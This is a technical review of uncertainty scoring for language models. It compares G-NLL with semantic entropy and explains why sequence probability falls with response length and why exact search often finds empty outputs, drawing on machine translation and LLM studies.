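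Aichberger and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial distributions with 20 or 100 possible tokens and responses of two to four tokens, which are small enough that every response can be listed. Greedy decoding found the most likely response in all but one setting, while their estimates of the entropy still varied a lot after many samples.

The paper also proves a bound on how many samples it takes to get close to the mode. If all the responses with a log-probability within 1 of the mode's have a total probability P, about 3/P samples give a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. In the example, three of the four responses are that close and P is at least 0.635, so five samples are enough. The corresponding bound for entropy grows with the square of the range of log-probabilities, which is large because some responses are extremely unlikely. But the bound for the mode is only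 useful if P is not tiny. For a paragraph, P might be one in a million, and the bound would be three million samples. We therefore can't conclude much about long responses from either the proof or the simulation.

A more basic limit is that this derivation uses another response from the same model as the outcome, rather than the right answer. The quantity 1 − p(y* | x) is the chance that a fresh sample would differ from the mode in at least one token. It would equal the chance of error only if right answers followed the model's own distribution. For the Victoria question it is 0.10, although the answer is wrong. Aichberger and colleagues accept that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, particularly if the training data consistently contained the same mistake. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the mode's probability separates right answers from wrong ones.

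### One greedy response against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on three question sets:

- TriviaQA, with more than 3,000 trivia questions
- SVAMP, with more than 300 elementary maths problems
- NQ-Open, with more than 3,600 questions that people had typed into Google Search

The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. Each was tested in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one further trained to follow instructions, for a total of six models. Each of the six answered every question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

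In every case, the researchers tested how well the score predicted whether the greedy answer was right. G-NLL used only that answer, while the other methods used ten further samples, drawn at whichever of three temperatures had worked best on separate questions. The researchers graded short phrases both by word overlap with a reference answer, which can mislabel answers, and with Llama 3.1 70B as a judge. They graded full sentences only with the judge.

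The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models and three question sets.

| Score | Responses used | Short phrases, word overlap | Short phrases, judge | Full sentences, judge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.677 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.690 |
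| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 10 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.707 |
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.721 |

G-NLL has the highest average in every column and ranks first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer type and grader. Its lead over discrete semantic entropy is only 0.014, but it needs about a tenth of the computation and no second model to compare meanings. The practical gain in accuracy is also small. When a system drops the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence, 72.9% of the rest are right with G-NLL, compared with 72.0% with the best other method.

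Three of the five losses are for the 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, where a form of semantic entropy did best on every answer type and grader. This model is the most similar in the test to those people use as assistants. The other two losses are for full sentences from the two Falcon Mamba models.

G-NLL may do well on short phrases partly because the sampling-based scores it is compared with are noisy. Fadeeva and colleagues found that when a model answers in a few words, 30% to 50% of the samples repeat an earlier one. Ten samples may then contain only five or six different answers, and a score based on them changes from run to run, while G-NLL stays the same.

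All the scores do much worse on full sentences. With the same judge, G-NLL averages 0.72 on short phrases but 0.62 on sentences, where single models range from 0.56 to 0.65. The running example suggests that the drop comes from wording that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The sentence about Canberra has a log-probability of −1.47, of which the city's name contributes only −0.36, while the choice to begin with "The" contributes −0.69, the largest part.

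It is unclear how much these AUROC values depend on the set-up. Farquhar and colleagues reported 0.790 for semantic entropy, while Aichberger and colleagues found 0.57 to 0.61, even though both used sentence-length answers and the five question sets in the first paper included all three from the second. The two papers used different models, graders and methods for comparing meanings, so I would not compare AUROC values across them.

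If the probability of the mode, the most probable response, is the right quantity, finding a more probable response should improve the score. When Aichberger and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with five-beam search, the average AUROC under word overlap rose slightly on short phrases, from 0.826 to 0.832, but fell on full sentences, from 0.62 to 0.57. The comparison is imperfect because the answers also changed, but the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy fell less on the same new answers, from 0.61 to 0.58. The theory does not explain why a closer approximation to the mode gave a worse confidence score for sentences.

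*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three from the G-NLL paper, later compared 14 scores and averaged over several judges. G-NLL was among the best three in 37.5% of the question-answering tests, behind length-normalised semantic entropy at 56.2%. Choosing the judge most favourable to G-NLL would have raised its share to 68.8%. Answer length alone, without any probabilities, was among the best three in 31.2%. Some of G-NLL's success may therefore come from length, since longer answers usually have lower probabilities and in these tests were apparently also more often wrong.

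### Answers of different lengths

The derivation gives a number for each prompt but does not show that these numbers are comparable between prompts. Suppose one question has a one-word answer with a probability of 0.80, and another calls for a paragraph whose most probable version has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Under the zero-one rule, the uncertainty is the chance that a fresh sample would differ from the most probable response, which is 0.20 for the first question and almost exactly 1 for the second. A system that accepts only answers with a probability above 0.5 would therefore reject every such paragraph, however reliable the model was on the subject.

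The main experiment hardly tests this, because Aichberger and colleagues computed each AUROC within one question set and one answer format, and so rarely compared a one-word answer with a much longer one.

Applying the zero-one rule to meanings would remove the part of the problem that comes from wording. The measure becomes one minus the probability of the most probable meaning. In the example, that meaning is now Canberra, and the measure is 1 − 0.365 = 0.635. Aichberger and colleagues define this version but leave testing it to later work. It needs several samples, so it takes more compute than G-NLL. Long answers would remain difficult, because two paragraphs that each make ten claims rarely agree on all ten. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled several answers to each question,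 and compared those answers with one another.

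## Why the probability falls as responses get longer

Language models give every token in the vocabulary some probability, so each token in a response has a probability below 1, and multiplying by it lowers the probability of the whole response. Even if every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token response has a probability of 0.37 and a 1,000-token response has 0.00004. Researchers met this problem well before neural language models. In 1995, *Unification-Based Glossing* scored English sentences from the frequencies of word pairs and triples, and compensated for the lower probability of longer sentences by adding 0.5 to the log-probability for every word.

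How fast the product shrinks depends on the text. A 50-token passage has a probability of 0.005 if each token has a probability of 0.9, but 0.90 if each token has a probability of 0.998. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports some sequences with probabilities above 0.90, compared with 0.270 for the two-token response "Sydney".

The product of token probabilities shrinks as a response gets longer, whether or not those probabilities are independent. Several papers nonetheless attribute the fall to their "conditional independence", among them Kuhn and colleagues, the survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (2023) and, more recently, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026). All three also describe the fall as exponential, which is true only if the average log-probability per token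 stays about the same as the text grows.

### Finished answers and prefixes

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a prefix, meaning a text that may still continue, as the total probability of all finished texts that begin with it. Extending a prefix can therefore never raise its probability. However, a shorter finished answer does not always have a higher probability than a longer one.

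A finished short answer is not a prefix of a longer one, because it has an end token where the longer answer has more text. Suppose the longer answer adds the tokens z to y. Both probabilities contain the factor for beginning with y, which cancels, so the longer answer is more probable whenever

p(z | y) × p(end token | y, z) > p(end token | y)

In the running example, adding a full stop makes the answer longer but at least five times as probable. After "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the full stop, which leaves at most 0.15 for the end token. The complete answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.04 without the full stop, compared with 0.23 with it.

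The shorter answer is certain to be more probable than any longer answer that begins with it only if the end token has a probability above 0.5 after it, since all its extensions together then share less than half. This rule doesn't apply if neither answer begins with the other. For example, the one-word answer "Canberra" has a probability of 0.135, below the full sentence's 0.230.

Sequence likelihood generally favours short responses because there are so few of them. The probabilities of all finished responses add up to at most 1, so no more than a thousand responses can have a probability of 0.001 or higher. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that for many popular kinds of model the total is exactly 1, so texts that never end have a total probability of zero. Long responses vastly outnumber short ones, so nearly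 all the long ones must have tiny probabilities.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) illustrates this with strings of the letters a and b, where all strings of the same length are equally likely. Suppose half of all outputs have ten letters and one in a hundred has a single letter. There are 1,024 ten-letter strings, so each has a probability of about 0.0005, while "a" and "b" each have a probability of 0.005. Ten is the most common length, but each one-letter string is about ten times as probable as any ten-letter string. For individual longer strings to be as probable as shorter ones, the total probability of all strings of a given length would have to double with each added letter.

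### Entropy adds up over tokens

The amount by which a typical response's log-probability falls with each token is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. The negative log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, and the average of each term over the tokens the model could draw is the entropy at that step. Averaging over whole responses sampled from the model gives the chain rule for entropy:

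average of −log p(y | x) = H₁ + H₂ + H₃ + …

Here Hₜ is the entropy at step t, averaged over all the texts that could have come before it. Responses end at different steps, so *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) treats a finished response as if the model kept generating end tokens with probability 1, which adds no entropy.

As a small check, suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). Four equally likely tokens can follow A, and only one can follow B. The first step has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The second has 1.386 after A and 0 after B, which average 0.832 when weighted by probability. The two steps sum to 1.505, which matches the entropy computed directly from the five possible responses, four with probability 0.15 and one with 0.40.

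If the entropy averages 0.5 nats per token, a typical 20-token response has a log-probability of −10 and a typical 200-token response has −100. The corresponding probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, although the average uncertainty per token is the same in both.

The average entropy per token varies a lot in practice. Yang and colleagues report it as a branching factor, which is the exponential of that entropy. The branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so an entropy of 0.5 nats corresponds to a branching factor of 1.65. The last two columns are derived from Yang and colleagues' measurements.

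| Model and task | Branching factor | Nats per token | Typical log-probability of 200 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, writing stories | 4.05 | 1.40 | −280 |
| The same after training on example responses | 2.35 | 0.85 | −171 |
| The same after further training on preferences | 2.17 | 0.77 | −155 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science and maths questions | 1.28 | 0.25 | −49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, same questions | 1.23 | 0.21 | −41 |

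These are rough figures for the distributions after top-p sampling at 0.9, so the unmodified entropies would be somewhat higher. The questions also used a lower temperature than the stories, 0.6 instead of 1. Still, the figures show that a response's probability depends on its entropy per token as well as its length. At 0.21 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer would have a log-probability of about −207, which is higher than a 200-token story from the base model would have.

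Yang and colleagues found that the entropy also changes within a response, usually falling as the text grows, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the entropy jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Later tokens therefore tend to reduce the response's probability by a smaller percentage than early ones, so the probability falls more slowly than it would at a constant rate.

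### What happens in long sampled text

The chain rule gives an average over all responses, but a user sees only one. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that a single long text also stays close to its own entropies. Write hₜ for the entropy of the distribution from which the model drew token t, given the text it had actually written. As n grows, the difference between

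−(1/n) log p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) and (1/n) (h₁ + … + hₙ)

becomes smaller than any fixed amount, with a probability approaching 1. This is a form of the asymptotic equipartition property, a standard theorem of information theory. It holds under these conditions:

- The model itself sampled the text, and the score uses the same distribution that it sampled from.
- The prompt is fixed.
- Every token that the model can draw has a probability above some minimum, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

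The textbook version also assumes that the source behaves the same way throughout the text, in which case the average converges to a single number, the entropy rate. Language models don't meet this assumption. The new result holds without it but doesn't guarantee a single rate, so two long responses to the same prompt can have different average entropies.

The proof uses the gap between a token's negative log-probability and the entropy at its step. This gap averages zero whatever came before, so gaps at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. If a typical gap is 1 nat, the total negative log-probability of n tokens typically differs from the summed entropy by about √n nats, and the per-token average differs by only about 1/√n. At an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, a 20-token response has a log-probability of about −10 ± 4.5 and a 200-token response has one of about −100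 ± 14, so random variation in sampling will almost never make the longer response more probable.

For long sampled text, the sequence log-probability is roughly minus the length times the average entropy per token. If one response is ten times as long as another and their average entropies differ by a fifth, nearly all of the difference in score comes from length, and little comes from the average entropy, which could indicate how sure the model was.

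Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on texts of up to 512 tokens from GPT-2 and up to 10,240 from Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens at each step. In the runs they plotted, the average stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy. Yang and colleagues saw the spread shrink within about the first ten tokens for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The negative log-probability per token can differ widely from the average entropy when the model did not write the text itself. When Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama to score a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT, it was several standard deviations above the average entropy. For excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, it was below the average entropy because the model had memorised them. On *Alice*, the entropy averaged only 0.08 nats per token, and the model gave the correct next token a probability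 of about 0.99. Even so, they expect a sampled copy to depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

Entropy measured on sampled text also can't predict how fast a greedy response's log-probability falls with length. In another of their examples, a model with two tokens repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. The greedy response, which is also the most probable text, never switches and has a log-probability of −10.5 after 100 tokens. A typical sampled text of the same length switches about ten times and has a log-probability of about −32.5, so the greedy score falls at about a third of the rate.

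Protein models show the same pattern. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) found that length explained about 75% of the variance in one model's log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood would fall with length even in a perfectly calibrated model, because each amino acid adds some uncertainty. The paper suggests that models may misjudge where a sequence should stop, but the decline alone is not evidence of this.

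### One prompt or several

Developers compare scores either to choose among several answers to one prompt or to decide which answers to different prompts need checking. Length affects the two comparisons differently.

Answers to one prompt come from the same distribution, so the ratio of their probabilities is how many times more often the model would write one than the other. The model would write "Sydney" (probability 0.270) twice as often as "Canberra" (0.135). Answers to the same prompt differ in length because they differ in form and detail, so a long, careful answer is compared with a short one that makes fewer claims. Anything that lowers the log-probability of all the candidates equally, such as a difficult name they all contain, doesn't change their order.

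These shared effects no longer cancel when we compare responses to different prompts, so sorting by this score would mostly order the questions by how long an answer they need.

A test that pools responses to different questions can hide whether a score separates right from wrong responses to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right and all ten score 1, while one response to the second is right and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5, so the score is useless for choosing among responses to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) tests this directly by pairing right and wrong responses to the same question and measuring how often the right one has the higher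 confidence.

Zhou and colleagues then tested five reasoning models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. They used four scores averaged over tokens, which removes the direct effect of adding more terms. Averaged over the question sets, every score on every model was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, separating right from wrong responses was close to guessing. Information about difficulty was available early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues used the early scores to decide how many responses to sample and the late ones to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy and generated 82% fewer tokens than a plain majority vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.7%.

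### Whether "bias" is the right word

Vashurin and colleagues call sequence likelihood biased with regard to length, and write that models often give longer outputs "disproportionately low probabilities". Individual long texts can have low probabilities without any error in the model. The phrase could also mean that models produce long texts less often than they should, which would be an error.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) illustrates how even a perfectly trained model can give bad outputs the highest probability. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad outputs. A perfect model would give each bad output a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract about 8 × 10⁻³¹. It would therefore rank the bad outputs first, even though sampling would produce one only once in a trillion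 tries. The bad outputs rank higher because there are few of them, and they needn't be short. An empty output is an extreme case, since there is only one.

The sequence probability is correct as the probability that the model writes a particular string, but it has a length bias when read as confidence in the answer. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) isolated this bias with 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow. They had the model Gemma 4 answer each question, then inserted counting sequences ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens into its reasoning before the same answer. At every length they checked that the answer was still the model's greedy choice. The summed negative log-probability of the reasoning and answer rose as they added filler, even though the answer and its correctness stayed the same.

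In ordinary use, however, length can carry information about correctness. Kuhn and colleagues point out that longer answers may really be more uncertain when the task is to match a short reference answer, as in TriviaQA. Braun and colleagues found that wrong responses from three reasoning models were longer than right ones on all four of their question sets, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times as high. Length alone, with shorter responses counted as more confident, had an average AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, depending on the model. A score that falls with length captures some of this signal, and a correction that removes all effect of length would lose it. But these figures compare responses to different questions, so they don't show that longer answers to the same question are more likely to be wrong.

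## How strongly trained models prefer short outputs

Searching for a model's most probable output is the most direct way to see how far its probabilities favour short outputs. Machine translation researchers, who did this first, found that the better a search was at finding probable translations, the shorter and worse its translations were. For many sentences, the most probable output was empty, meaning that the model's first token was the end token. The researchers had been looking for the most probable translation because they expected it to be the best.

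### Wider beams, shorter translations

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, described a model they had deployed to suggest chat replies. Even after billions of training examples, it was biased towards short replies, and its accuracy sometimes fell when beam search kept more candidates. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation quality also fell when the beam was too wide. Quality peaked at a beam size of 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian.

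In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam much further for a Russian-to-English model. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

| Beam size | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 24.9 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Length relative to the reference | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

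With a beam of 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. Length accounts for nearly all of the loss in BLEU, since adding a fixed reward per word to the scores brought BLEU at that beam size back to 25.7. The effect also varied with the direction of translation. Increasing the beam from 10 to 200 lowered BLEU from 30.0 to 19.4 for French to English, but only from 25.8 to 24.3 for English to French, which was trained on the same small dataset.

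### Finding the mode exactly

Even with a very wide beam, beam search can miss the mode, the model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search that is guaranteed to find it. Adding tokens can never raise a text's probability, so once the search has a complete output, it can drop any partial output that is already less probable than that output, along with all its continuations.

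The question about Australia's capital shows how this works. Suppose greedy decoding has already found the sentence about Canberra, with a probability of 0.230.

1. "Canberra" as the first word has a probability of 0.15, so the search drops every response that begins with it.
2. "Sydney" has 0.30, so the search continues. With the end token the probability is 0.270, which becomes the new value to beat.
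3. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has 0.28 and survives, but the full stop lowers it to 0.24, so the search drops it there.
4. Every other branch also falls below 0.270.

"Sydney" is therefore the mode, even though the search skipped most possible responses. Stahlberg and Byrne start with the beam search result and try the end token first at each step, which often gives them a high score early on that other responses must beat.

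They ran the search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model:

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Mode missed | Empty translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The usual search methods gave good translations only because they often failed to find the most probable one, the mode. Beam search with a beam size of 100 missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. A larger and better model had empty modes for 25.8% of sentences, and two models with other architectures had them for 41.2% and 47.7%.

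Stahlberg and Byrne then restricted the length of the output, using only part of the test set because exact search takes much longer under such restrictions. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length, so ruling out the empty translation only led to other short ones. When they fixed the length to that of the beam search translation, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. With the length of the reference translation, it scored 37.9. The most probable translation of a given length was therefore good, and the probabilities were unreliable only for comparing translations of different lengths.

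### Empty modes in language models

In 2023, Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters by storing intermediate results in a way that uses less memory. They gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, which was trained only to predict text, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it further trained on instructions and responses.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty response |
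| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 0.00011 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 0.000018 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.0000025 |

Training on full responses made empty modes much rarer, but some of the non-empty modes were no better. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with a single answer, while the prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were generally more open-ended.

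Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable translation of each exact length up to 12 tokens, using a Chinese-to-English model. Nearly all the results were fluent when the length allowed a full sentence. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had the highest log-probability, −7.91. The best four-token translation, "Four people died", had −9.22, and the best ten-token translation had −10.63. The extra detail in the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", raised the log-probability to −9.60.

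Evidence on newer models is mostly limited to narrow beams. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisits the problems that Koehn and Knowles listed, using Llama 2 models trained to translate, and suggests that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models. But its main comparison uses a beam of only 5, which rarely caused trouble in older models either. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested two recent translation models but limited the beam to 7 because of the earlier results with wide beams.

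There is indirect evidence that newer models have sensible modes for short answers. Fadeeva and colleagues ran beam search with Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions. For 22.7% of the questions, the ten answers it found had more than 84% of the total probability, so at least one had more than 8.4%. An empty response could be the mode for these questions only if its probability were also above 8.4%, which is hundreds of times its typical probability under LLaMA-7B. We can't infer from this what the most probable paragraph would be.

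### Label bias and the budget

Murray and Chiang attribute the preference for short outputs to label bias. A model that predicts one token at a time divides the whole probability of the beginning of an output among the possible continuations. If the model assigns too much probability to the beginning, its later predictions can't reduce that total.

Their example is a model that translates "un hélicoptère" word by word. After "a" it can write "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", but after "an" it can only write "autogyro". Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a" and 0.4 to "an" before it has seen the second French word. If the three nouns after "a" are equally likely, each of those translations has a probability of 0.2, and "an autogyro" is the most probable translation at 0.4.

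The end token is an extreme case, since nothing can follow it and its full probability goes to one output. To keep the empty output from scoring higher than the best complete translation, the model must give the end token a lower probability at the first step than that whole translation will receive, before generating any of it. Murray and Chiang compare this to setting a budget for the rest of the sentence. In one example, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation, "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", had fallen below that by the third step.

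The end token ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens in that example, so narrow beams avoid the problem by dropping the empty translation at the first step, before the correct one has become less probable. This doesn't explain why the model gives the end token too much probability at that step. Murray and Chiang expected weaker models to make this error more often. Consistent with this, the empty translation was less often the most probable output in Stahlberg and Byrne's larger model. But the amount of training data can't explain the difference between the two French-English directions, which used the same data.

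### What training rewards

Sountsov and Sarawagi trace the error to the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting each token and never compares whole responses. Suppose the right response has many tokens and a wrong one has only one. The difference between their log-probabilities, called the margin, has two parts:

margin = (log-probability of the right first token − log-probability of the wrong one) + sum of the log-probabilities of the later tokens

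The second part is negative and usually becomes more negative with length, so the right response scores higher only if the first part is large enough to offset it. But once the first part is fairly large, increasing it further barely improves the training objective. With two possible first tokens, raising it from 10 to 20 improves the objective by less than 0.00005. If the right response has 20 more tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6, the second part is −12. With a first part of 10, the wrong response's log-probability is then higher by 2, even though the model almost always chooses the right first token.

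One experiment used artificial data in which the best correct response always had a true probability of 0.54 and the wrong one 0.40, whatever the length of the correct one. Without regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small), the model learned the true margin between the two. With a moderate penalty, it mistakenly ranked the wrong response first whenever the correct one had more than two tokens.

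Sountsov and Sarawagi's argument depends on limited training data or regularisation. They accept that a large enough model trained on unlimited data would give correct probabilities for outputs of all lengths.

### Label smoothing

Developers commonly train translation models with label smoothing, which typically sets the target probability of the correct token to about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows that this lowers the log-probability of a plausible output by about 0.105 per token. Label smoothing also gives every token, including the end token at the first step, a minimum probability, which is about 0.000003 for a vocabulary of 32,000. A model that fitted these targets perfectly would therefore give any output of 121 tokens or more a lower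 probability than the empty one.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, trained models with and without label smoothing and decoded 200 sentences with a beam of 512. For German to English, smoothing raised the share of empty translations from 43% to 52.5%. Their figures for a 20-word translation show how:

| | Average log-probability per token | 20-word translation | Empty translation |
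| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without smoothing | −0.40 | −8.0 | −8.94 |
| With smoothing | −0.51 | −10.2 | −9.41 |

Label smoothing lowered the probability of the empty translation, but it lowered the probability of the full translation more. Since 43% of the translations were empty even without it, smoothing makes the problem worse but isn't the main cause. Liang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they widened the beam from 4 to 200 for English to German, BLEU fell by 2.8 points with smoothing and by 2.1 without.

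Shi and colleagues found that the end token is a second cause. The same token ends every sentence, so the model has to make it very likely at some positions and almost impossible at others. They argue that some of its probability leaks to positions where no training sentence ends. To test this, they used a different end token for each output length. The log-probability of ending immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The translations still had only 0.74 times as many tokens as the references, so some preference for short outputs remained.

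### Low-entropy distractors

All three explanations so far involve some fault in the model or its training. But in the earlier example of the scientific abstracts, even a perfect model had a bad output as its mode, because its training data included a few bad outputs. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors, because they vary less than the good ones, and calculate how common they have to be for one of them to be the mode.

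Suppose there are N equally likely good outputs, and a share ε of the training examples has instead one of 10 equally likely bad outputs. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The bad outputs are more probable when

ε > 1 / (1 + N/10)

The noise has to exceed 1/3 when there are 20 good outputs, such as the possible translations of a simple sentence, but only 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for the 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, and every real dataset has more noise than that.

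Noise that varies a lot has the opposite effect. If each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, a sampled story has ten errors on average, but the most probable story has none. (The chance that a sample has no errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.)

The same calculation helps explain the results for the three LLaMA models. The single empty response is the mode if it is more probable than each good answer. With LLaMA-7B's typical empty-response probability of 0.00011, this takes about 9,000 equally likely good answers, compared with about 55,000 for Alpaca and 400,000 for Guanaco. A factual question has far fewer good answers than any of these numbers, while a request for a story has far more.

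Under Yoshida and colleagues' translation model, the empty translation was more often the most probable output for longer source sentences, even though its probability fell as the source got longer. Longer sentences have more good translations, so the probability of each one fell faster than that of the empty translation.

Bad training data can't be the whole explanation, though. Shi and colleagues removed every pair with an empty translation from their German-English data, so a perfect model of those data would never produce one. Yoshida and colleagues also attribute the empty modes of a small GPT-2 model to model error. That model was trained on clean short stories and gave an empty ending a probability of about 0.0005.

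The explanations therefore work best together. Models give slightly too much probability to ending immediately, because of noise in the data, the shared end token or limits of training. When a task has so many good outputs that each is very improbable, this tiny error is enough to make the empty output the most probable one.

### Tasks with one right answer

If this is correct, empty modes should be rare when there is only one good output, even with the same kind of model. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) tested models that inflect words, such as turning the German "Bruder" into its genitive plural "Brüder". The models write one character at a time, so the outputs have several tokens, but nearly always only one form is right.

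Across 90 languages, the mode of the Transformer inflection model was never empty. Most of the translation studies also used Transformers. Widening the beam from 1 to 100 changed the inflection model's accuracy only from 90.34% to 90.37%. The model typically gave the empty string a probability of 0.0014, more than ten times what LLaMA-7B typically gave an empty response. The empty string was still never the mode because the most probable inflection was far more likely, with a typical probability of 0.54.

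With a hidden Markov model, an older type of model, 2.03% of modes were empty. The main exceptions were languages with very little training data, such as Zarma, which had only 56 training examples and for which 81.25% of modes were empty. Forster and colleagues therefore think that either ambiguity or a lack of data could explain the translation results, and their experiments don't show which.

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, showed that the same holds for whole sentences. They trained Transformers of the same size to translate and to correct grammar, without label smoothing. Translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and dropped sharply with wider beams, while the quality of grammar correction levelled off after a beam size of 10. The grammar model's most probable correction had 40% of the total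 probability on average, and beams wider than 10 always found it. For translation, a beam size of 500 still missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair.

They also measured ambiguity directly, by how much several human translations or corrections of the same sentence differed. Among sentences of similar length, models spread probability over more outputs when the sentence was more ambiguous, and greedy decoding missed the mode more often. This suggests that the main factor is the number of good outputs rather than length itself.

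### What matters for confidence scores

A confidence score usually applies to a response that a model has already written. A more probable empty response doesn't change the written response's probability or its rank among other responses. A long sampled response is also unlikely to be the model's most probable output.

Empty modes matter for the theory behind G-NLL, which Aichberger and colleagues derived from the probability of the mode. For most of the prompts given to LLaMA-7B, the mode is an empty response, and its probability has little to do with whether the model knows the answer. G-NLL avoids this problem because it uses greedy decoding, which usually misses such modes. Empty modes may not explain why replacing greedy decoding with a beam of 5 made the score worse on full sentences, since Stahlberg and Byrne found no empty translations even with a beam of 10.

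Sequence probabilities are hard to compare across lengths even when no one is searching for the most probable output. If a developer scores blank responses, fragments or stock refusals alongside full answers, those outputs may get the highest raw probability and so be ranked as the most confident. Exact search gives good results when the length is fixed, which suggests that the score is more useful for choosing between responses of similar length to the same prompt.

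Label smoothing also affects scores when no search is involved. Liang and colleagues added up the probabilities of the 200 translations that beam search found for each English sentence. With smoothing, their German model gave these sets an average total probability of 3.1%, but the sets contained the reference translation 13.6% of the time. Without smoothing, the total was 9.7%, much closer to 13.6%. The penalty of 0.105 per token comes to 10.5 over 100 tokens, which divides the probability of a response by more than 30,000.

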